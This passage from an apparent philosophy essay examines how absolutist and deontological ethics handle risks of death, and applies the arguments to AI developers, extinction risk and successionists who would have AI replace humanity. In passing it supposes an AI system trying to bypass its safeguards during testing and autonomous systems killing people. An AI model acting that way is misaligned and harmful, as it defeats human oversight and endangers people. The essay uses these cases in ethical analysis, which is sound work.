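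The figure for accidents that kill 50 or more people comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those installations to be just tolerable after improvements. In practice the figure seems to have had less force than the individual limits. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors of major chemical sites to consider both kinds of risk, but said its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because of the total.

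This limit applies to the chance of killing at least 50 people in one accident, whereas total risk, as defined above, is the chance of killing at least one. Deaths scattered across the country do not count towards the limit. HSE can therefore tolerate industries practically certain to kill someone every year, just as most people tolerate courts practically certain to convict someone innocent. An absolutist could copy the arrangement, with one limit on the risk to each person and another on the risk of mass death. If the second were strict enough, it would forbid Joe to bomb the building or destroy a city, but would still allow the courts to stay open. The absolutist would have to explain, though, why fifty deaths at once are worse than fifty separate deaths. HSE can appeal to society's concerns, but an absolutist needs a reason related to the victims' rights.

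### When everyone dies or nobody does

The risk that someone dies is at least as high as the risk to any one person and at most the sum of everyone's risks. Where it falls in that range depends on how the deaths are connected. Suppose a policy exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, so that the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the risks are independent, someone is practically certain to die. If the policy will kill either everyone or no one, the probability that someone dies is one in a million, the same as the risk to each person.

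Human extinction is the clearest case of this. Let p be the probability that a transition policy kills everyone, and suppose that it otherwise kills no one. Then p is both the total risk and the risk to each person alive. The polluter could get below the individual limit by using the river, which divided the danger among a million people, but a developer whose system may kill everyone cannot reduce each person's risk by spreading it. If the limit on individual risk is 0.1% and p is 0.2%, the policy is absolutely forbidden, even though eight billion people share the danger.

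Much of the disagreement about whose risk to count therefore disappears. An absolutist who limits individual risk and one who limits total risk will reach the same verdict on such a policy if they set the same limit. It also doesn't matter that nobody knows the victims' names, since everyone would be a victim. Each person can object to the whole of p without adding anyone else's claim to her own.

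The risks from several such policies also fall on the same people. Suppose three developers each release a system with an independent 0.04% chance of killing everyone. Each risk is below a limit of 0.1%, but together they expose every living person to a risk of about 0.12%. In the skier case, the defender of individual claims could say that each risk fell on a different man. Huemer answered that two risks can also fall on the same person. He granted that such cases were rarer, but risks of extinction always fall on the same people.

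But the individual limit allows the same risk of killing everyone as of killing one person. With a limit of 0.1%, a large enough benefit could justify a policy with a 0.05% chance of killing all eight billion of us, or four million expected deaths. The example of the building with 500 people showed the same weakness on a smaller scale. An absolutist who finds this intolerable needs a limit that falls as the number of possible victims rises, such as the one Barrington proposes.

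HSE's guidance for chemical sites extended the 50-death figure by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of people killed, so an accident that kills 500 people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 50,000 a year. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never intended this use, and says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. Probably no one could show that a new technology is that safe, so a limit this low would in practice be close to zero tolerance. Some people may think that is right for extinction. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

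When a catastrophe would leave survivors, however, the risk to each person can again be much lower than the risk that someone dies. Suppose that a policy has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills one person in a hundred, and that nobody can tell beforehand who would die. The risk to each person is 1 in 10,000, well below a limit of 0.1%, so a large enough benefit could justify the policy even though it has a 1% chance of killing 80 million people.

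## Risking deaths without intending them

A limit on risk applies equally to a developer who dreads a fatal accident and to one who would welcome it. Many absolutists think this leaves out what matters most, which is what the agent intends. Catholic moral theology treats the ban on intentionally killing innocent people as absolute, but hardly anyone who flies a plane or releases an AI system intends to kill anyone.

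The doctrine of double effect says when someone may cause a harm that she foresees but does not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a 1949 statement of it by Joseph Mangan, which has four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
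4. The agent has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Some versions, including the one in RRM Academy's *The Principle of Double Effect in Ethics*, add a fifth condition, which is that there must be no less troubling way of achieving the same good.

A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die, may meet all of these conditions. A pilot who bombs the same people to frighten their government does not, because their deaths are his means. One test of whether deaths are a means is whether the plan would have failed without them. In 1867 a bomb meant to free Irish republican prisoners from a London jail killed twelve people who lived nearby. A court convicted Michael Barrett of murder on the ground that the bomber must have known that deaths were likely. But the plan would have gone no worse if every neighbour had survived, so under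 double effect the case against the bomber depends on the fourth condition.

That condition usually involves weighing the harm against the benefit. When the harm is only possible, its probability presumably counts too. Double effect therefore forbids some unintended deaths but sets no absolute limit on them. If the reason is grave enough, an agent may go ahead even when she is certain that people will die.

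### Why a ban on intended killing seems to avoid paralysis

Huemer observes that the zero-tolerance rule might be plausible if the constraint covered only a feature that many acts have no chance of having. The intention to kill seems to be such a feature. A military pilot may not know whether there are civilians below him, but he may know for certain that he is not trying to kill any. The man with the toaster can be just as sure that he is not trying to burn his neighbour to death.

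An absolutist could therefore forbid any chance of an intended killing and still permit everyday acts such as making breakfast. She would not have to set a probability above which risks are forbidden. Small risks also could not add up to a forbidden one, because a thousand acts that are not meant to kill anyone do not together amount to an intended killing.

But the absolute constraint then no longer covers unintended deaths, however likely they are, including the death of the person in the way of Foot's driver. This should especially trouble an absolutist about rights, because the person in the way seems to have the same claim not to be killed whether the driver wants him dead or only wants to get past.

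### Doubts about one's own intentions

Jackson and Michael Smith object that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Huemer develops the point by arguing that an agent might have an unconscious intention to harm someone. Even without proof that unconscious intentions exist, this possibility raises the probability of an intended killing above zero for almost every act, so the absolutist again faces paralysis. Huemer suggests that an absolutist could escape by forbidding only conscious intentions to harm.

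Tenenbaum's more fundamental reply is that whether someone has complied with a rule about intentional acts depends on what she did intentionally, not on what she believes about it. He imagines a guilt-ridden climber who thinks he deliberately let his companion fall, when in fact a spasm loosened his grip. Despite his belief, the climber has not broken a rule against intentional killing. On this view, an agent chooses by acting with an intention, rather than by assigning that intention a probability as if it were one more possible outcome.

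This seems right for individuals but is harder to apply to organisations. A laboratory might have a founder who wants AI systems to take humanity's place, engineers who want to cure diseases and investors who want a return. It is not obvious whose aim counts as the aim of releasing a system.

### When the intended victim may be innocent

Huemer thinks a second objection is more serious. Most absolutists permit intentional harm to some people who are not innocent, such as murderous attackers. The marksman on the mountain knows that he intends to kill the skier but not whether the skier is innocent, so the absolutist still has to say how probable the skier's innocence must be before shooting is absolutely forbidden. The only answers are the zero-tolerance rule, the certainty rule and a probability threshold.

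One might try to avoid this by considering what the marksman intends. An act can be intentional under one description but not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* gives the example of someone who intentionally throws a baseball in the air but unintentionally breaks a window. Perhaps an act is absolutely wrong only if it is intentional under the description "harming someone innocent". The marksman hopes that the skier is a murderer, so he would not break this rule however likely it was that the skier was innocent.

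The terror bomber is Huemer's counterexample. A pilot plans to bomb a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Many innocent people will almost certainly die, though the shorter war will save many more. Any reasonable version of double effect has to condemn this, but the pilot can defend himself under each of three accounts of what makes an act intentional under a description:

| What the account requires | The pilot's defence |
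|---|---|
| The agent intends the act to be of that kind | He did not care whether the people he killed were innocent |
| The agent's plan succeeds fully only if the act is of that kind | Killing a city full of enemy combatants would have served him just as well |
| Being of that kind is part of the agent's reason for the act | He wanted to frighten the enemy, and the victims' innocence was no part of his reason |

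Defenders of double effect will answer that he intentionally killed people he had good reason to believe innocent, and that this is enough. They are surely right, but they must then say how strong that reason has to be, which raises the question about the skier again.

The argument shows that double effect cannot make probability entirely irrelevant. But it applies only to agents who intend to harm someone and are unsure whether that person is innocent. An absolutist who opposed all intentional killing, even in self-defence, would escape the argument, though few would go that far. The argument also matters less for transition policies than for wars and trials, because the doubt about these policies is whether anyone will die. Nobody seriously doubts that the people a new AI system might kill are mostly innocent, and many of them are children.

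### Playing roulette for a slice of toast

Even if intention does not settle every case, it might explain why some risks are worse than others of the same size. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, imagines driving every Sunday for pleasure, which puts Jones, who lives near the road, at a one-in-a-million risk of death. Suppose that playing Russian roulette on Jones, with one bullet in a million chambers, would carry the same risk and give the same pleasure. Many people think that the drive is permissible but the roulette is not.

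McCarthy suggests that they are probably moved by the thought that intending a bad outcome makes an act harder to justify than merely foreseeing it. He does not insist that they are right, but says that if they are, a theory of rights can make permissibility depend on the agent's intentions as well as on the risk and the benefit. He also uses this distinction to argue against the view that people have a right only against high risks. The distinction seems to concern outcomes that we have a right not to suffer, so if Jones had no right against a one-in-a-million risk, it could not explain why the roulette is wrong.

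Smith gives the counterexample of a man with a broken toaster who plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour only because a third party will make him a slice of toast if he does. Being willing to run this risk for something so trivial seems hardly better than wanting to run it.

A defender of McCarthy's suggestion might say that the man does intend the risk, because it is his means of getting toast. Smith is not convinced, because although the game is clearly a means, it is less clear that the danger is. He adds that if the danger counts as intended here, it must also count as intended when the man uses a toaster, since in both cases the man foresees that his means will put his neighbour at risk.

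The last step seems to need more argument. A safe toaster would make the same toast, but the third party may be offering the toast because the game is dangerous. If he would not offer it for a game with unloaded revolvers, the danger is part of what the man gives in return. But Smith could say that the third party only likes to see triggers pulled and would offer the toast for an unloaded game too. The danger would then not help the man get the toast, and playing with loaded revolvers would still be appalling.

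Cavanaugh's *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* describes an older dispute behind this one. Anscombe held that the difference between intending and foreseeing is crucial to judging acts, while Thomson held that it matters only to judging agents. Thomson's view fits the man who switches on his toaster solely to endanger his neighbour, since he seems to be a bad person doing something permissible. Smith's cases are strong evidence that intention does not distinguish the roulette case from the toast case. But because they involve tiny risks, they are much weaker evidence that it makes no difference whether a bomber is trying to kill people.

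### Tenenbaum on killing and endangering

Tenenbaum also thinks that moral rules apply primarily to intentional acts, but he does not limit them to what the agent intends. Someone who knowingly kills has broken a rule against killing, even if she foresaw the death without intending it, so his view can forbid Foot's driver to go on. But he rejects the idea that a 10% risk of killing is a killing with a tenth of the weight.

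His argument starts from the claim that someone can usually do a thing intentionally only if she knows that she can do it. If a soldier is ordered to run at a six-minute-mile pace and does not know whether he can, he can only try. Similarly, a man who has forgotten what he promised his wife cannot set out to keep the promise. He can buy yogurt in case that was what he promised, but this is a different act. His ignorance changes which acts are open to him, rather than attaching a probability to the act of keeping his promise.

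Tenenbaum concludes that risky acts need rules of their own, and gives an example of a theory with three:

- Do not kill.
- Do not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
- Trivial risks to others are permissible for the sake of small goods.

The second rule might permit a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, but not one to make another driver apologise for cutting in. The third might allow a parent to take a child with a severe nut allergy to a public place.

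Tenenbaum has a reply to critics who suspect that "endangering" is just a name for a range of probabilities. He says he shoots so badly that a man might be more likely to die as a passenger in his car than as his target at ten metres, yet shooting at the man would count as endangering him and giving him a lift would not. Even if probability helps to fix the boundary between these two kinds of act, it may matter only because the difference between them matters. The boundary is also vague, so a man whose bullet will very probably hit a bystander cannot justify the shot by aiming a millimetre further away from her. This gives an absolutist a better answer to the charge of arbitrariness than a numerical threshold does, though she still has to say what makes an act count as endangering someone.

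The view also implies a duty to investigate. If someone beside a terrorist may be a bodyguard or a passer-by, the rule against killing bystanders requires a shooter to find out which before firing. By the same reasoning, a developer that could learn from testing whether its system will kill people must run the tests, rather than treat the possibility as one more risk to weigh.

### When the stakes rise or the risks repeat

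A theory that does not multiply probability by harm has to explain why the same small chance can matter more when the harm is worse. Tenenbaum imagines charging children $20 to pet his llama, Larry. He knows that Larry does not spit, so it is permissible for him to let a girl called Laura pet Larry, even though being spat on would upset her. Then he learns that llama saliva would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He might now have to refuse, even though Larry is no more likely to spit.

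He suggests that with so much more at stake, he may no longer know that Larry will not spit. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge depends on the stakes. If it does, a laboratory could know from its tests that a system is safe for drafting letters without knowing from the same tests that it is safe to put in charge of a power grid.

In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a man brings his dog to work in a large building where a colleague is allergic to dogs. She would have a reaction only if a lift broke down with her and the dog inside, so his occasional rides impose a trivial risk. Then he becomes the lift operator and spends all day in the lift with his dog. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day now puts her in significant danger. Tenenbaum regards bringing the dog every day as a further act, which can be wrong even though each ride would be permissible. A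 developer that releases a new version of its system every week may be in a similar position, and it cannot defend the whole programme by defending each release separately.

For an absolutist, the weakness is in the second rule, which allows someone to endanger life for a very significant good. The man who fires a pistol from a metre away probably knows, in the ordinary sense, that he is about to kill, so the first rule forbids it, which is an improvement on the certainty rule. But someone who spins a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded arguably does not know that it will fire, and a developer whose system has a 30% chance of killing everyone does not know that it will kill. If only the second rule applies to them, a large enough benefit could justify either act. An absolutist could add an absolute rule against seriously endangering innocent people, but she would then have to say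 which dangers are serious, and would be close to adopting a probability threshold again.

### Intending to replace people while risking their deaths

A laboratory run by successionists might intend AI systems to take over from humans but hope that nobody dies. Under the doctrine of double effect, we must consider the displacement and any deaths separately.

Whether the deaths are a means depends on the plan. If the aim is for AI systems to make the decisions that steer the future, the plan succeeds even if everyone survives, and any deaths are a side effect. If the aim is a world without humans, the answer depends on the timetable. Over several centuries, humanity could end because people freely chose not to have children. But suppose the plan requires a region to be empty within ten years, its residents have nowhere else to go, and the developer cuts off their food. The developer might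 say that he needed only their absence, and would have been just as pleased if they had all left. This defence is no better than the terror bomber's, because he is using starvation to get rid of people who cannot leave.

Anyone who intends replacement intends the displacement too, rather than causing it as a side effect. If people have a right to their homes or to a say in their government, a developer who tries to take these away without their consent intends to infringe that right, even if he does not intend to kill anyone. His lack of intent to kill may not excuse the deaths either, because Mangan's first condition for double effect requires the act itself to be at least morally indifferent. An armed robber whose gun goes off by accident cannot appeal to double effect, and neither can someone who causes deaths while seizing control of a country.

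An actor can also use the risk of deaths as a means without intending the deaths themselves. For example, a state might deploy a weapon system that it cannot reliably control in order to frighten its rivals out of attacking. The state does not want the system to kill anyone, but it relies on the risk to help deter its rivals. On McCarthy's suggestion, imposing this risk would be harder to justify than imposing an equal risk as a side effect.

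In most transition policies, the developer intends neither deaths nor danger, so the natural charge is recklessness. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence as failing to notice such a risk when one should have. A developer who releases a system after reading tests that show a 5% chance of fatal accidents may be reckless, while one who never thought to run the tests may be negligent. A developer who avoided the tests because he suspected what they would show seems reckless rather than negligent. Morally, he is reckless when he releases the system, even if no one is harmed.

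A risk is reckless only if it is unjustifiable, so whether an act is reckless depends partly on its benefits. Taking a 5% risk of someone's death may be reckless in a game but not in an effort to stop a plague. An absolutist who forbids only intended killing, and judges everything else by whether it is reckless or meets the proportionality condition, will therefore judge most transition policies much as a moderate deontologist would.

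This gives successionists a new argument. The happiness of future artificial minds could not justify a government in deliberately killing ten thousand people to make room for them. But if it counts towards a proportionate reason, it might justify a policy certain to kill ten thousand or ten million people as a side effect. An absolutist can reply that creating new beings is not the kind of good that justifies killing existing ones. Successionists could then point to existing patients who might die if medical advances came later. The absolutist could also use the fifth condition. If another year of testing would make the transition safer and sacrifice little of the expected good, immediate release is not the least troubling way to achieve that good. This reply becomes stronger as the promised future gets longer, since one year is a tiny part of a civilisation lasting millions of years.

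### When an autonomous system does the killing

A developer might also argue that the AI system does the killing and he doesn't. When someone sells weapons to a murderous dictator, we would normally say that the seller enables killings but that the dictator and his soldiers do the killing. If the absolute constraint prohibits only killing, and not enabling it, the constraint might not apply to the developer of an autonomous system.

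The fact that the system selects its actions without further instructions cannot be enough to show that the people behind it don't kill anyone. In Huemer's war example, a computer picks the city that Joe's missile will destroy, and Joe still kills a million people. Similarly, Laura's parents would not accept that the llama's owner had done nothing to her just because the llama spat.

The dictator is different because he can understand the reasons against murder and choose to ignore them. If an AI system cannot do this, it is more like the missile or the llama, and whoever releases it is responsible for what it does in much the same way. If it can, the system is itself a killer, and the developer may be better described as having enabled it. Successionists who expect AI systems to be persons have more reason than most to say that the developer only enabled the killing, but this hardly helps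 their case, since they would be proposing to hand the world to AI systems that had murdered the people they replaced.

Even then, the developer differs from the arms dealer because he trained the system, whereas the dealer had no part in forming the dictator's character. The developer may not have chosen the disposition that led the system to kill, since training can produce dispositions that nobody intended. But he made a dangerous agent and released it among people who had not agreed to the danger. A rights theorist can hold that these people have a claim against being endangered in this way, whether or not we call it killing.

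The distinction between killing and enabling matters more when other people intervene. Suppose a customer removes the system's safeguards, against the developer's instructions, and directs it to kill his enemies. The customer is then the killer, and the case against the developer depends largely on how foreseeable the misuse was. The distinction matters much less when the developer keeps control. A developer who sees that the system is about to kill someone, and could switch it off but doesn't, is more like a driver who fails to brake than a bystander who fails to help.

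## Rules without a single fixed threshold

A fixed limit on probability must be set at some particular number, and it can permit each of two risks alone while forbidding them together. Some philosophers have tried to keep absolute constraints while avoiding these problems, either by comparing each act with its alternatives or by measuring risk differently. Others give each possible killing a large but finite weight, which is simpler but gives up absolutism.

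### Lives before headaches

Most people would say that nobody may kill an innocent person to spare others a mild headache, however many others there are. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, asks how this judgement could extend to acts that only might kill. (One consideration has lexical priority over another if it always comes first, as the first letter of a word comes before the second in a dictionary.)

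Treating a death as infinitely bad does not work, because it makes every risk of death equally bad. Suppose a patient will die unless a doctor gives him one of three drugs. Each would cure his disease but might also kill him, with a chance of 1 in 5 for the first drug, 1 in 100 for the second and 1 in 10 million for the third. Any fraction of an infinite loss is infinite, so all three drugs have the same expected value, and the doctor has no reason to avoid the first.

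Lee-Stronach's *Moral Priorities Under Risk* (2018) gives each outcome more than one score instead. In Smith's version, a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The doctor first compares the expected scores for deaths, which are −0.2 for the first drug, −0.01 for the second and almost 0 for the third. She must therefore give the third drug, and would consider headaches only if two drugs tied on deaths.

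On its own, this scoring is nearly as strict as zero tolerance. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 1-in-10-million chance of killing someone. Staying at home scores better on deaths, so the friend must put up with the headache, and so must any number of friends. Lee-Stronach and Smith therefore ignore risks below a small minimum. The full procedure has four steps:

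1. Ignore every outcome whose probability is below the minimum.
2. Adjust the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to 1.
3. Choose the act with the best expected score for deaths.
4. If several acts tie on deaths, choose the one with the best expected score for headaches.

With a minimum of 1 in 5 million, the fatal crash drops out and the driver may go:

| | Score counting every risk | Score ignoring risks below 1 in 5 million |
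|---|---|---|
| Driving to the pharmacy | (−1/10,000,000, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Staying at home | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Smith does not intend this as a way to save time. If the driver takes the possibility of a crash seriously, the trip becomes a matter of life and death, and the headache no longer counts. He and Lee-Stronach also let the minimum vary with how much is at stake and how much time the agent has.

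The procedure still contains a threshold, but unlike the ordinary threshold rule, it lets an absolutist compare risks when every option carries a serious one, instead of forbidding everything. The driver of the lorry without brakes should therefore steer left. Above the minimum, however, the procedure is very strict. An absolutist about rights would reserve the first score for killings and put all other goods, including lives saved, in the second. A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would then rule out a vaccination programme that saved a thousand people, as long as doing nothing was less likely to kill.

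### Boris, Doris and the poisoned pills

Barrington objects that the verdict depends on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. Boris and Doris are military commanders who each want to test the same kind of missile. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building full of civilians, and the commanders are allowed to ignore outcomes with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. This is a single outcome with a probability of 0.4%, so he is not allowed to fire. If Doris's missile malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, which contain 99 and 101 people. These are two outcomes with a probability of 0.2% each, so she can ignore both and is allowed to fire. Yet the two tests are equally likely to kill civilians, and the expected number of deaths is 0.4 in both cases.

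Smith describes a similar problem with a pile of 10 million pills that look alike. Ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If handing a friend any poisoned pill counts as one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is low enough to ignore. This applies to the painkillers as well as the poisoned pills, so there are no outcomes left to score.

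Lee-Stronach prevents this collapse by ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most probable one, so at least one outcome always remains. Barrington shows that the verdict still depends on how outcomes are divided. Suppose an act has a 99.8% chance of being safe and a 0.2% chance of killing someone, and the agent may ignore any outcome less than 0.003 times as probable as the most probable one. The ratio is 0.002 / 0.998, or about 0.002, so she may ignore the death. Now divide the safe outcome in two, according to whether an unrelated coin toss lands heads or tails. The ratio becomes 0.002 / 0.499, or about 0.004, which is above the threshold, so the act is forbidden.

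An absolutist could fix this by adding together the probabilities of all the outcomes in which an act breaks a constraint before deciding whether the risk is negligible, as Barrington recommends. But she would then be limiting the total probability that an act breaks a constraint, so she faces the same problem with the two skiers as before.

Ignoring small risks causes further problems even if everyone agrees on how to divide the outcomes. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician is allowed to ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary vaccine dose has a 1-in-100-million chance of being fatal. Adding a chemical that turns the dose pink raises the chance to 1 in a million. Both risks are below her threshold, so she has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose.

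Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers a related objection to his theory by letting the ignored risks break ties. The clinician would then choose the ordinary dose. But if the pink dose cost a penny less, there would be no tie, and she could save the penny by using a dose a hundred times as dangerous.

Ignoring a risk also makes protection against it look worthless. Barrington imagines a bet that costs a penny and pays $1 billion if an event with a 1 in 365 chance happens. Someone who ignores the event sees only the loss of a penny. By the same reasoning, a developer entitled to ignore a catastrophe could refuse to pay for a cheap safeguard that is useful only in that catastrophe. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson similarly object that Smith's theory lets people ignore risks they could easily reduce. Smith replies in part that people may ignore such risks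 but do not have to. This seems inadequate when the risk falls on someone else, who would reasonably want the developer to have a duty to buy the safeguard.

### Comparing an act with its alternatives

Lee-Stronach's impossibility result applies to theories on which an act's own prospects alone determine whether it is absolutely forbidden. One response is to let the answer depend on the agent's other options, but Lee-Stronach shows that this is not enough by itself. If the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, and each good adds the same amount of value whatever else the act involves, then enough good will outweigh any wrong and the constraint will not be absolute.

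He therefore combines the comparison with a ranking. The agent first chooses the acts that do best at avoiding wrongs, and considers the good they would do only to break ties. This resembles the scoring in the pharmacy case, except that the agent ignores no risks. Lee-Stronach proves that the rule meets all of his conditions:

| Condition | How the ranking meets it |
|---|---|
| The theory gives a verdict on every act | Each act scores higher than, lower than or the same as its alternatives |
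| It permits some acts that might break a constraint | The best available act may still carry a risk |
| It forbids some acts that are not certain to break one | A riskier act loses to a safer one |
| Of two equally good acts, it permits only the less wrongful | The less wrongful act scores higher |
| It treats morally equivalent acts alike | Equivalent acts have the same score |
| No amount of good can justify the wrong | Good results only break ties |

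The second condition is weaker than it seems. The rule permits risky acts only when nothing safer is available, so it forbids making toast, which is slightly more likely to kill the neighbour than eating the bread untoasted. Barrington makes the same objection to ranked scoring that counts every risk, and quotes Shelly Kagan's description of people huddled in a corner and trying not to breathe too loudly. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that under this rule the slightest chance of avoiding a wrong takes priority over a certainty of doing good.

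His other version is more lenient. It uses the ceiling on the value of ordinary goods from his work with Lazar, but the value of these goods diminishes only when they compete with avoiding a wrong. This might deal with Barrington's case of Gary, who seemed to have no reason to spend a dollar on saving one more life because he was already saving five million. If nobody's rights are at stake, there is no ceiling, and Gary should spend the dollar. But Gary is choosing a car, and driving always has some chance of killing someone. If that chance is enough for the ceiling to apply, it will apply to almost every choice anyone makes. Otherwise, an absolutist has to say how great the chance must be.

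Lee-Stronach acknowledges that a ranking or a ceiling may look contrived to give the right answers. He defends both by arguing that the value of doing good depends on how one does it. He imagines a society that could secure its happiness by torturing an innocent child. Someone can hold that no amount of happiness would justify the torture without thinking that the child's life is infinitely valuable. She can say that the happiness has little or no moral value as a reason for the torture, because it would be gained by torturing a child. Kant similarly held that nothing else, including happiness, has value without a good will, and Lee-Stronach finds related ideas in Frances Kamm's work.

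This is a better explanation than infinite value, and it gives an absolutist a reason not to count the happiness of future artificial minds in favour of killing people now. It works less well for risks. If a laboratory takes a one-in-a-million risk and nobody dies, it is unclear why the resulting benefits should have lost all their value. A partial loss is easier to believe, which favours the ceiling over the strict ranking. But the explanation gives no way to work out how much value a given risk takes away.

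### Measuring risk by how abnormal the harm would be

Smith keeps a limit on risk but measures risk by abnormality, which is how much special explanation a harm would need beyond the act itself. A fatal fire from making toast would need a good deal of special explanation, unlike a fatal shot from one of the 100,000 revolvers, which would need none.

To turn this into a rule, Smith ranks the ways things could go by how normal they are, giving the most normal a rank of 0. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal cases in which the act causes it, minus the rank of the most normal cases in which the act takes place at all. When a man plays roulette on his neighbour, the neighbour's death has an abnormality of 0, however many revolvers there are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a death caused by making toast has an abnormality of 7. If everyone has a right against acts that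 would harm them with an abnormality below 5, the roulette infringes the neighbour's right but making toast does not. An absolutist can therefore forbid the roulette and still permit making toast.

Smith tentatively suggests that abnormality matters to rights because it is connected with responsibility. If making toast kills the neighbour, part of the cause is something like faulty wiring, which the man did not know about or control, so he is not fully responsible. The roulette player is fully responsible if the neighbour dies, however small the chance was.

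Measuring risk by abnormality also avoids the problem of adding up risks. To explain how at least one of two accidents, A and B, happened, we need to explain only one of them, so the abnormality of "A or B" is the lower of the abnormalities of A and B. If each skier's innocence would be above the limit for abnormality, the marksman may therefore shoot both without contradiction. Whether he may shoot at all depends on his evidence. If he knows only that 4% of such skiers are innocent, this skier's innocence would need no explanation, so he may not shoot. If he overheard the skier planning the murders, the skier's innocence would need an explanation, such as a joke that the marksman misunderstood.

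The same principle resolves the pill case. No pill is a more surprising choice than any other, so dividing the outcomes finely does not make the poisoned ones negligible. In Smith's theory, nobody may give someone a randomly chosen pill to cure a headache, even if only one in a billion is poisoned. How we divide the outcomes can still affect some verdicts, but he proves that further division always stops making a difference at some point.

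The account also seems to handle the airline case better than Isaacs's knowledge rule did. A crash would need an explanation, such as an engine failure, so the airline may fly regardless of what its records show about the odds.

However, an abnormal harm can be very likely. Smith returns to the man who dumps a chemical in a river with a million people downstream, but now a high fence keeps people away from the water and trespassers face prosecution. If someone is harmed, we need an explanation of why she climbed the fence. The harm to each person may therefore be abnormal enough that the dumping infringes nobody's right, even if it still has a 64% chance of harming somebody.

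Smith points out that the polluter would not be fully responsible for harm to a trespasser, and says that anyone who still thinks the river case is worse than the pond case must appeal to something besides rights. An absolutist may find that hard to accept, because some trespassers are children. In his work on lexical priority, Smith calls it troubling that his theory could let people ignore a highly probable harm, and he suggests a more demanding limit when the stakes are high. A limit on probability would rule out the worst cases, but it would also bring back the fixed number that the absolutist wanted to avoid.

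### Would a catastrophe caused by AI be abnormal?

Whether an event would need special explanation depends on the evidence. Lundgren and Stefánsson argued that Smith's theory would let people ignore the danger of high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials, because high levels are unusual. Smith replied that a low average does not mean that a high reading would need special explanation. It would need one if someone had thoroughly tested these particular materials and found them safe.

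By the same reasoning, a developer cannot call a catastrophe abnormal merely because earlier AI systems have rarely done serious harm. That record is like an average radon level, and the developer needs evidence about the new system itself, such as thorough tests under realistic conditions and safeguards that would all have to fail before anyone died. If the system had tried to bypass its safeguards during testing, a disaster would need less explanation. Similarly, Smith says that a traveller without symptoms or a known tick bite may ignore the possibility that he has Lyme disease, but a rash would need explaining if he did not have the disease.

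It can be permissible to ignore a risk even if the possible catastrophe is very large. In an example Smith takes from Dylan Balfour, driving to one shop rather than another slightly raises a shopper's chance of hitting a diplomat's car, which could wreck urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore this risk and choose between the shops by price and distance. Some people who dismiss the danger from AI think of it in much the same way, as a long chain of events that would each need explaining.

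Others think no long chain is necessary, because a capable system with a dangerous disposition might do great harm just by acting on it. These two groups could agree on every test result and still disagree about what would be normal. They cannot settle this dispute by ranking outcomes by abnormality, because they would have to agree on what is normal before they could construct the ranking.

When nobody understands a system well enough to say what would have to go wrong for it to kill people, there is little support for the claim that a disaster would need special explanation. It seems more reasonable to treat the disaster as one of the normal outcomes. The rule would then be stricter than a limit of 0.1%, because the developer could not satisfy it merely by showing that the chance of disaster was one in a million. The rule could also be more lenient than that limit. A system with many safeguards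 and hundreds of millions of users might be practically certain to kill someone, but the rule would still permit its release if each death involved a sufficiently unusual series of failures.

### Giving a killing a finite weight

Huemer's remedy is to give up absolutism and assign the reason against killing an innocent person a finite weight, W. If an act has a probability p of killing one, the reason against it has a weight of p × W. Suppose that W equals the value of saving 100 lives. An act with a 4% chance of killing an innocent person is then permissible if it saves more than

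0.04 × 100 = 4 lives,

so the marksman may shoot the first skier to save ten people. If he shoots both skiers, the expected number of innocent people he kills is 0.08. He needs to save more than eight lives, and he saves twenty. The cost and the benefit double together, so permission to shoot each skier adds up to permission to shoot both.

The same calculation gives sensible results in most of the cases that troubled the other rules:

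| Act | Expected innocent deaths | Lives it must save to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Boris fires his missile | 0.4 | 40 |
| Doris fires hers | 0.4 | 40 |
| Joe shoots the leader's brother | 0.101 | 10.1 |
| Joe bombs the building | 50 | 5,000 |
| Joe destroys a random city | 1,000,000 | 100 million |

Boris and Doris now get the same answer, and destroying a city needs far more justification than shooting one man.

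The drawback is that enough good can justify a killing that is certain. With W at 100, the surgeon in Transplant could kill a healthy patient if his organs would save 101 others. A higher W only raises the number of lives that must be saved. At a million lives for each killing, the certain death of all eight billion people alive would need a benefit equal to eight quadrillion lives. Successionists who count each happy artificial mind as a life saved can imagine a civilisation larger than that. A deontologist who uses expected value can avoid this conclusion only by denying that goods add up in the usual way. Lee-Stronach reads Lazar as denying this, at least when a person faces a series of decisions.

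Supporters of finite weights can reply that people accept this kind of trade whether they admit it or not. Smith quotes Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's version of the argument. Many people say they would never accept a gamble between death and $10, however small the chance of death, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Someone who drives across town to collect $10 similarly risks other people's lives for money.

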